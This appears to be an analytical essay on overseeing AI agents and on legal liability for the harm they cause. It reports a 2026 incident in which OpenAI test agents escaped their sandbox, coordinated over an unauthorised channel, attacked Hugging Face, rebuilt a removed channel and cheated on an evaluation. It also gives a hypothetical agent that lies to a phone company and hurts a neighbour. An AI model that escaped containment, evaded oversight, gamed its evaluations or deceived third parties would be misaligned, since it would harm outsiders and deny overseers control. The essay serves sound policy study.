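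Anthropic sees this as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is reasonable, and good supervisors of people work in much the same way. But the reasons for interrupting are less reassuring. In 32% of cases, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user had already received enough help. The number of interruptions is therefore a poor measure of how often people prevented harm, and it doesn't measure how often users should have interrupted but didn't.

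Claude also stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, and it does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but not when it is confidently wrong.

Longer runs are harder to watch, because few people will look at a screen for 45 minutes. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

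Anthropic's figures for other companies' agents, which use its models through a programming interface, cover a wider range of work. From a sample of nearly a million actions, Anthropic estimated that 73% had a person involved in some way and that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible. Anthropic's own model classified the actions without access to everything its customers' systems did, so the estimates could be too high or too low.

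People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. In Pew Research Center's *Expert essays on human agency and digital life*, the computer scientist Raymond Perrault argued that human control matters more as errors become more likely and more serious. Complex tasks aren't always riskier than simple ones, since even a one-line email may end a career. But an agent has more chances to make mistakes on complex tasks, where people were least involved.

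### Handing the checking to a machine

Anthropic has responded to routine approval by automating it. In "auto mode", a second AI system reviews each action, allows safe ones and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's systems. Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

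In the experiment with paid testers, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people mostly approved. If that held in ordinary use, the check would keep users much safer than a stream of requests they don't read. Anthropic also found that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

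Auto mode also changes who has control. Previously, the user decided whether an action was acceptable, even if badly. Now Anthropic's system decides first, using rules Anthropic wrote. When it blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions herself. She can switch auto mode off, but people tend to leave defaults alone.

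The check also comes from the same company as the agent, so both could miss the same problems. During the false alarms of 1980, officers had satellite and radar data that didn't pass through the faulty computer. A user of auto mode has no similar independent evidence unless she inspects the result herself. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

An automated check for danger wouldn't necessarily prevent delegation regret either, because an ordinary email to a professor isn't dangerous and the students still wanted to read it first. It might work better to have software screen the hundreds of small steps and ask the user only about the few that commit her to something or reach another person. She might read these requests if there were only a few in an afternoon, perhaps three.

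### The breach of Hugging Face

These studies concern people who chose to use an agent. The incidents of 2026 also affected people and companies that had delegated nothing.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given them a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to keep them isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 joined the attack. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"?* attributes the attack to roughly 1,200 agents, apparently counting every agent on the channel. METR judged that the agents' main aim was to learn how the evaluation would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

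Hugging Face, the victim, went public before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and coverage in Fortune, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and then moved to contain them. OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reports on 26 August. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

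David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told CBS News that OpenAI had removed the agents' usual guardrails for the test, which he compared to removing prisoners' handcuffs. The breach is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary OpenAI product would attack somebody, but better evidence about containment. A laboratory that removes an agent's internal restraints depends entirely on the barriers around it, and in this test those barriers failed.

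In an earlier case, OpenAI seems to have acted much faster. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes research on a mid-June incident involving OpenAI's agents and a German website. The agents used the work of others to cheat on their task. A day after OpenAI found out, the agents' activity fell sharply, probably because the company intervened. OpenAI has since acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident", but about 12 weeks had passed by the time Clark wrote about it on 7 September. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework for when and how to share such incidents. Clark, who co-founded OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, thinks agents will increasingly find their own ways to communicate as they become more capable.

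These cases prove that agents can get out of their developers' control, but not how often it happens. Estimating the rate would require knowing how many similar tests ended without trouble and how many incidents nobody noticed or reported. In the Pew essays, Neil Davies warned that with large autonomous systems "mistakes get buried and failures aren't shared".

### A machine society or a bad sandbox

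People who agree on what happened at Hugging Face still disagree about how to interpret it. Rao describes two extremes in *walter mitty effects in ai incident*. Some commentators see the beginnings of a machine civilisation, in which agents formed institutions and passed a culture on to their successors. Sceptics see an ordinary security failure, with a badly built sandbox, excessive privileges and an irresponsible test.

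Investigators can't easily determine the agents' motives from their written reasoning. Newport points out in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* that a language model's stated reasoning may be plausible but unrelated to how it reached its answer. This is a good reason to be cautious about METR's suggestion that the agents were trying to understand the scoring. Investigators can, however, confirm the messages the agents exchanged and the systems they entered without trusting the agents' explanations.

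baronca offers a more moderate interpretation in *AI*, a newsletter by one of the researchers behind a January 2026 paper on malicious AI swarms. On this view, the agents coordinated without becoming conscious or needing to. They shared discoveries, divided the work and, according to OpenAI's account, rebuilt a communication channel after it was removed.

The rebuilt channel may be the most important detail for the people responsible for control, because a group that replaces what its overseers take away needs continued monitoring even after OpenAI repairs the sandbox. If a weak sandbox were the only problem, OpenAI could fix it and run the test again.

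### Why controlling each agent may not control them all

Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that safety will depend on the world AI agents share as well as on making each model well-behaved. There are several reasons to think they are right.

Small risks add up when there are many agents. Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of escaping its limits on a given day. A single agent would run for an average of about 1,000 days before escaping. With 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one escapes that day is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. If agents can share what they learn, one that escapes may quickly help hundreds of others do the same.

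A group can also do harm when every agent does as it was told. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) describes a fictional disaster in 2028 that starts with a minor bug at a major internet provider. Companies' agents respond by automatically renting servers from other cloud firms, and agents at those firms react in turn. To see how such a cascade could start, suppose four cloud firms can each handle 100 units of work and each currently handles 80. If one fails and its customers' agents divide the work equally among the other three, each of those firms will be overloaded with almost 107 units, even though every agent made a sensible choice for its own customer. If each firm had started with 70 units, the same failure would have left the other three with about 93 each, which they could handle. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal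 any difference between the two situations.

Groups of agents also produce more than people can read. One person spending ten seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face case would need nearly five working weeks to read them all. Investigators can use AI to search them, but they then depend on another AI system to choose what they see.

OpenAI could stop the Hugging Face agents once it found out, because they all belonged to it. But if a thousand households' agents requested the same phone company's cheapest plan in one night, each household could stop only its own. The phone company could slow or refuse the requests, though it might also turn away customers who had done nothing wrong. The institutions that Lee and colleagues recommend, such as shared limits on how quickly agents may act, would be useful in such cases.

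Groups of agents are sometimes no harder to control than single agents. When agents need a common channel, their overseers can watch them in one place, and the sharp fall in activity in June suggests that intervention can work. CBS News gives examples of useful groups, such as hospital agents that retrieve records and coordinate admissions. Nobody yet knows how the difficulty of controlling groups changes as they grow, which baronca calls the open question.

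### What would show that oversight works

Companies can already count approvals and interruptions, but these counts don't measure whether people stop the right things. Planting a command, as Anthropic did in its experiment, is a better method, and companies could do this regularly with consenting customers. A company might replace one request in every 500 with a harmless imitation of a dangerous one, then report how many imitations users caught, how many genuine requests they wrongly refused, and how both figures changed during a long session. Users who knew about the drills might also pay more attention.

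To find out which kind of supervision works best, a company could randomly assign willing users to approve every action, approve a plan, rely on an automated check, or combine that check with personal approval for anything irreversible. It should measure harm to outsiders as well as to users, and ask users whether the agent did anything they wouldn't have allowed, because a count of damage would miss the students' discomfort over the email.

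Rates of serious incidents are harder to estimate because even a long record without one is weak evidence that the rate is low. If 1,000 independent test runs produce no escape, the true rate could still be as high as three in 1,000, by the standard rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of runs. For a company with a million runs a day, that rate would mean 3,000 escapes daily. Companies would therefore need to publish the number of runs alongside the incidents and near misses, and outside investigators would need enough access to check these figures.

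Tests should also cover whole groups of agents. Evaluators could close a communication channel or switch off half the agents, then record whether the agents still running stop, carry on or find another way to communicate. They should also record how long this takes, because a legal duty to keep a person in charge achieves little if the damage is done before that person can act.

Regulators could also track the share of incidents that a developer discovers before the victim does. This would be easy to calculate if developers had to report incidents nobody else had noticed. Otherwise a company could improve its score by looking less carefully.

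## Who answers for what an agent does

If an agent causes harm before anyone stops it, and no person or organisation fully answers for that harm, there is a responsibility gap and the loss stays with the victim. This affects the balance of power, because victims who can make others compensate them have some power over them, even if the victims never agreed to deal with an agent.

Suppose the mother tells her agent to "get our phone bill down". The phone company gives a discount to households with three numbers at one address, and she has two. The agent searches her email and finds an old invoice from the plumber who lives downstairs. It tells the phone company that his number belongs to the family and gets it moved to their plan. His phone stops working for four days and he loses £2,000 of work. The mother didn't ask the agent to lie and didn't know that it had. She got the agent from a firm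 that sells a household-assistant app, and an AI laboratory developed the model it runs on.

### Three possible defendants

The phone company may owe the plumber something for moving his number without asking him. His claims against the other three parties are harder.

He could sue the mother as the agent's principal. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) looks to the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law. Under its rules, principals are liable for wrongs an agent commits within its actual authority, for wrongs they later ratify, and for their own carelessness in choosing or supervising the agent. The mother would answer that she never authorised a lie, and that buying a popular app and letting it work isn't careless. Her position would be weaker if she kept the discount after learning how the agent had won it, because a court might treat that as ratification.

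The plumber might do better against the firm behind the app. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that anyone who hosts an AI program for others should have to make it reasonably safe and should be liable for foreseeable harm to users and third parties. The plumber would ask why the app could transfer a stranger's number without checking with anyone. The firm would reply that the mother set the goal and the laboratory trained the model.

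In a claim against the laboratory, Ayres and Balkin would compare the model to a product with a defective design, which courts judge by weighing its risks against its usefulness. If several companies helped to build the system, each one's duty would depend on its role. The laboratory would probably say that nobody could have foreseen the harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, expects developers to argue this when a harm came about in a novel or obscure way, and contends that accepting the argument would put responsibility in the wrong place. Whether the harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how specifically a court describes it. Nobody could have predicted the plumber's invoice, but the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues gave developers good reason to expect that an agent with a general goal might lie to reach it.

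Kolt calls this the "many hands problem". Each defendant can blame the other two, and £2,000 is too little to justify suing all three. Courts in many countries are also reluctant to award damages for carelessness that costs someone income without injuring them or damaging their property. This reluctance long predates AI and could defeat the plumber's claim even if a careless human assistant had caused the mix-up, so an uncompensated loss doesn't always mean that AI has opened a gap in the law.

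### An agent without intentions

Some legal wrongs depend on what a person knew or intended. If a human assistant had told the phone company that the plumber was family, a court could ask whether the assistant knew this was false. Ayres and Balkin start from the view that today's AI programs don't have intentions the way humans do, so a law that requires intention might let everyone who uses them escape liability.

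They propose two solutions, both familiar from other areas of law. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and could also judge the people behind it by an objective standard, such as reasonable care, regardless of what those people intended. Where a human would owe a higher duty, as a financial adviser may owe a client, a company that uses AI for the same job should owe it too.

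Ayres and Balkin defend this by considering why intentions ever matter in law. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for online threats must show that he understood their threatening character. Without that requirement, people might keep quiet for fear of being prosecuted by mistake. A program has no liberty to protect and no fear of prosecution, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same benefit.

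However, the people who use programs do have liberties. If the mother could be sued for anything her agent said, she might go back to haggling with the phone company herself, or stop trying. Ayres and Balkin can reply that she would be liable only if she had been unreasonable. That standard protects careful users, but if the mother, the firm and the laboratory all took reasonable care, the plumber gets nothing from any of them.

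That gap may grow as agents improve. Discussing chatbots that falsely accuse people of crimes, Ayres and Balkin say users should currently check such claims before publishing them, but might reasonably rely on later models that seldom make things up. Errors would then be rarer, but a larger share of them would happen without anyone having been careless.

### What the law of agency offers

Agency law governs what happens when one person acts for another. Its main advantage here is that it accounts for third parties. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that computer scientists usually consider only an agent and whoever gives it a goal.

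Under the law, an agent given vague instructions has implied authority to do whatever it reasonably understands to be necessary for the task. In Riedl and Desai's example, a principal tells an agent to spend up to $100 on getting a document delivered by ten the next morning. The agent may choose a $95 courier over a $75 postal service it has reason to distrust. If it spends $150, it may have to pay the extra $50 itself. In the phone case, no human assistant would reasonably understand "get our phone bill down" as permission to enrol the neighbour.

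An agent also owes its principal loyalty. A human agent would breach this duty by secretly favouring certain sellers, and platform agents might favour sellers in the same way. In Riedl and Desai's example, an AI agent finds the same item at $425 and $450 and buys the more expensive one because its company has a deal with the seller. The way companies rank instructions increases this risk. OpenAI's February 2025 specification placed instructions from the platform and the developer above those from the user. Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to be loyal to their users within the law.

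An agent's loyalty to the mother protects her from the platform but leaves the plumber with no protection from her. An agent that serves only its principal may be more likely to harm other people. Kolt criticizes efforts to align each agent with a single user for this reason, and wants agents to serve a wider range of interests.

Other rules protect people who deal with an agent. If the agent has authority and reveals whom it represents, the contract binds the principal. If it hides the principal's existence, the other side can hold the agent itself to the deal. A principal who makes an agent look authorised, for instance by giving it a job title and business cards, may be bound even if the agent had no permission. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that without rules like these, principals could keep the profitable deals and disown the rest, and nobody would rely on agents.

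The law is most settled on contracts. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms. Riedl and Desai mention a chatbot that offered a lower fare than its airline's policy allowed. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline, Air Canada, to compensate the passenger and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

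### Where the comparison with human agents fails

A human assistant who lied about the plumber could be sued, sacked or prosecuted, but software has no money to pay damages and can't go to prison. Agency law spreads responsibility over three parties, and replacing the human agent with a program removes one of them. The mother can still say that the program exceeded its authority, but nobody can sue it for doing so.

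Kolt finds problems with each of the usual ways to control agents. Pay and penalties work on people because people care about money. A developer could train an AI agent to care about its own resources, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. An agent that valued its freedom might resist being switched off. Many failures come from incompetence, which incentives can't fix. Supervision has the weaknesses already described, whether people or other AI systems do it.

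Agency law could encourage recklessness. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs often depends on how much the principal controls the agent, so a company might reduce its liability by controlling its agents less, a warning Kolt takes from the philosopher Matthew Oliver. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to limit autonomy, because a court that applied the rule mechanically would favour firms whose agents nobody could control.

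Delegation between agents makes it even harder to tell who is responsible. A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only if the principal has indicated consent, or in an emergency when nobody can reach her. An AI agent might call on several others in a second, and the plumber might never find out they were involved.

Riedl and Desai are more optimistic about online shopping. Websites require a login and a means of payment, so an agent can't spend beyond its user's credit limit, and a bank can often reverse a payment if the agent bought the wrong thing. A reversal would help someone whose agent paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, as one shopping bot did. But it can leave the seller with the loss, the kind of one-sided arrangement agency law exists to prevent. It also wouldn't help the plumber, who didn't buy anything. Riedl and Desai concede that the checks fail when an agent can make promises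 before anyone verifies who is behind it. For example, bots book restaurant tables to resell, and if nobody turns up, the restaurant may have no customer to pursue.

Kolt suggests assigning liability based on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The table applies both criteria to the plumber.

| | How it could have prevented the harm | Could it pay £2,000? |
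|---|---|---|
| Mother | By reading the agent's messages as it sent them | Perhaps, with difficulty |
| App firm | By requiring consent before the agent changed anyone's number | Probably |
| Laboratory | By training the model more thoroughly not to deceive | Easily |

This seems a fairer guide than asking who was in control at the time. It points mainly to the app firm, which could have added the missing check most cheaply. But the richest company shouldn't always have to pay, since a laboratory can't inspect every app that uses its model.

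### Who should pay

Under negligence law, a firm pays for harm only if it was careless. Suppose the household app has a million users and, despite all reasonable precautions, one in 10,000 has an agent that does £2,000 of damage to an outsider each year. The 100 victims would then bear the whole £200,000 annual loss.

Strict liability would make the firm pay even if it had been careful. Spread over all the users, the cost would be 20p each per year. The victims would no longer have to examine the firm's training records to prove a mistake, though they would still have to show that the agent caused the harm. But the firm would also pay for harm it couldn't have prevented, and might withdraw a useful product if the bill were large or unpredictable. Users might also take less care because someone else would pay.

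Some rules are compromises between the two. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had until 9 December 2026 to put into national law, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. The plumber would still have to show a defect, and the directive doesn't cover lost income when there is no injury, property damage or loss of data. Ayres and Balkin describe an American bill from 2023 that would have imposed strict liability for AI's breaches of securities law unless the person responsible had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. That exception makes the rule work much like negligence, though the defendant presumably has to prove it was careful.

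No liability rule helps if the defendant can't pay. A firm with £5 million in assets that causes £50 million of harm can pay its victims only a tenth of what they lost. Its owners also have little more reason to prevent a £50 million disaster than a £5 million one, because either would cost them the same £5 million. Compulsory insurance would deal with both problems if premiums were lower for safer agents. But insurers need data on past losses to set premiums, and there is hardly any for new agents. A single faulty update could also produce claims from every customer at once, whereas a car insurer can expect only a few of its drivers to crash at the same time. And because agents couldn't operate without cover, insurers that refused it would in effect decide which agents could operate.

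A no-fault fund, financed by a levy on the industry, would pay victims without their having to prove who was responsible. This would suit the plumber best, as long as the fund covered lost income. It would also help when there was no firm to sue, for example because somebody had downloaded a model and run it at home. But it would weaken deterrence. Suppose one app harms somebody once per 20,000 users and a rival of the same size does so three times. Strict liability would cost them 10p and 30p per user. A flat levy would charge both 20p, so the safer firm would subsidise the other.

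For everyday losses, the best combination looks like strict liability for the deploying firm, insurance, and a right to recover money from the laboratory if the model was at fault. The victim would have one obvious defendant, and the companies could settle between themselves who ultimately pays. A small fund could cover losses caused by agents that nobody can trace. This arrangement would work less well for a national disaster, because the claims could exhaust any insurer's funds.

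### Making the agent a legal person

Another proposal is to make the agent itself answerable, as the law does with companies. An agent with legal personality could hold money, buy insurance and appear as a defendant. The A-corp discussed earlier is one version.

The main danger is that people would use such an agent to shield themselves from liability. A firm could give the agent £500, let it handle £1 million of business, and tell every victim to claim against the £500. Requiring a minimum amount of capital or insurance would help, but lawmakers could require that of the firm without creating a new kind of legal person. Giving agents assets to protect also brings back Oliver's conflict of interest.

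Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including Roman associations, companies, Hindu idols and rivers. All of them have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents, by contrast, can act without legal status and sometimes without any identifiable human in a responsible role. If she is right, making an agent a legal person would achieve little unless the law also required a human officer, and that requirement could work without legal personhood.

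Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also think the law doesn't need to make agents legal persons. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, they distinguish between an entity's status, the attribution of its conduct to someone, and the governance that makes liability work in practice. A court can attribute an agent's conduct to a developer, deployer or user without deciding whether the agent has any rights. Gervais and Nay propose factors for deciding when to treat that conduct as intentional, and apply their approach to wrongful-death claims against a chatbot company.

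Some legislatures have ruled out legal personhood for AI, including Idaho's in 2022 and Utah's in 2024. These laws prevent people from avoiding responsibility by assigning it to the AI itself, but they don't specify who should pay for the harm it causes.

### Human oversight in the EU

European law concentrates on preventing harm. Under the AI Act's rule on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, overrule it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Under a separate article, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

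Article 14 mostly gives power to the employees who oversee a system. A job applicant whom the system wrongly rejects benefits only if one of them notices the mistake and acts on it, and the article gives her no compensation. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for putting the duty to address automation bias mainly on providers, although a user's working conditions can cause it too. It also finds the duty to enable awareness hard to enforce. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, most testers approved a dangerous action even though they had a working way to refuse it, so a company could probably satisfy much of Article 14 while its staff approved nearly everything.

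The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't count on another delay. High-risk systems already in use by then generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives companies a reason to launch early and change little, but agents change so often that few may stay exempt for long.

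A phone-bill agent doesn't appear to be on the high-risk list. The rule that matters more to the mother's household, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is that people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system. The phone company's staff would know they were talking to software, but the rule doesn't require the agent to prove that it speaks for everyone whose number it wants to move. Riedl and Desai's disclosure duty would also require the principal to be identified.

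National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the European AI Office can now inspect companies and fine them up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day an infringement continues. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion could be fined up to €5 million a day. Such fines may deter companies, but they don't go to the victims.

### Bans, audits and promises in the United States

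California has banned firing decisions made by AI alone. The ban directly protects people who delegated nothing, since employees rarely choose the software their employer uses. It also keeps a human manager involved, which is what people worried about gradual disempowerment want. But it is hard to decide when a decision is no longer made by AI alone. A manager who confirms 200 dismissals in an afternoon has taken part in each of them, but has done little more than defer to the software. The ban would protect employees better if employers had to record what the manager looked at and how often she disagreed.

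Audits give power to outsiders. California has a register of AI auditors, and Illinois SB 315 deals with independent audits. A register makes it easier to check who an auditor is, but can't by itself make an audit thorough or require anyone to commission one. Independence depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, because a company can drop one that is too critical. Third parties benefit if auditors test how an agent affects them and publish the findings, and they would benefit more if they could use those findings in court.

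The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reported in "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development" (September 2026) that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed it. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It could still matter indirectly, because Riedl and Desai expect courts to look favourably on companies that follow good practice. The plumber's lawyer might cite a broken promise as evidence of carelessness, though a judge wouldn't have to agree.

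### Rules written for agents

Most of these rules concern AI in general, but in January 2026 Singapore published a voluntary framework specifically for agents. It advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can reach, and to decide in advance which steps need a person's approval. In the phone case, either precaution could have kept the agent away from the plumber's number. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has begun work on standards for agents, including how to identify them and what authority they have. Kolt also supports identifiers, along with activity logs, because a victim can't sue anyone until he knows whose agent it was.

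Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level of autonomy an agent may have with particular tools in a particular setting. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays within that level. An outside body, perhaps a government institute or a nonprofit such as METR, would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. Other agents could read the certificate before agreeing to work with the certified agent. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or setting changed.

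The mother could learn from a certificate how much the agent was likely to ask her, but much less about what it might do to her neighbour. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that needs one simple approval can be about as risky as one that needs none. Certificates would therefore be more useful if they also listed what an agent can change, such as accounts, payments and other people's data. An insurer could then charge more for an agent with wider access.

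The table compares the rules and proposals by whom they empower and which side of the wider argument they support.

| Rule or proposal | Who gains power | Does it bind? | Protection for third parties | Whom it helps in the wider argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU human oversight | Staff who supervise the system | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Indirect | Those who want limits on autonomy |
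| California's firing ban | Human managers | Yes | Direct, for employees | Those worried about gradual disempowerment |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditors | Yes | Indirect | Those who want institutional checks |
| White House accord | Company boards and auditors | No | Weak | Those who want institutional checks |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents | No | Indirect | Those who want agents to act, within limits |
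| Autonomy certificates | Certifying bodies | Only a proposal | Indirect | Those who want limits on autonomy |

The current rules don't guarantee the plumber his £2,000. They also don't require a household's agent to be loyal to the household, so they do the least for people who hope agents will strengthen ordinary customers.

### Small developers and large ones

Complying with rules like these costs money, which may burden small firms most. A £200,000 audit takes 0.02% of revenue at a company with sales of £1 billion, but 10% at one with sales of £2 million. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues more generally that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes while giving Brussels more time.

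Good practice can protect large companies too. Riedl and Desai recount how eBay spent almost $20 million a year on trust and safety, which helped it defeat the jeweller Tiffany in a case about counterfeit goods. They mean this to encourage AI companies, but a start-up can't buy the same defence. Kolt sees another danger in the rule that specialists owe a higher standard of care. Large developers might avoid making specialised agents, such as those for medicine or law, and leave them to smaller companies that would make them less safely.

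The EU has answered part of the objection. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* reports that firms with up to 750 employees and €150 million in revenue will have fewer registration and documentation duties and better access to supervised test environments. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also lists simpler documentation among the changes. Paperwork is a sensible thing to cut because it costs a small firm nearly as much as a large one.

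Reducing a small firm's liability would be harder to justify, since the plumber loses the same £2,000 whoever made the app. Liability and insurance costs also grow roughly with the number of users, so they burden a small firm less than a fixed audit does. At 20p per user, the maker of an app with 5,000 users would owe about £1,000 a year on average. But a single claim would cost the firm £2,000, so it needs affordable insurance more than an exemption.
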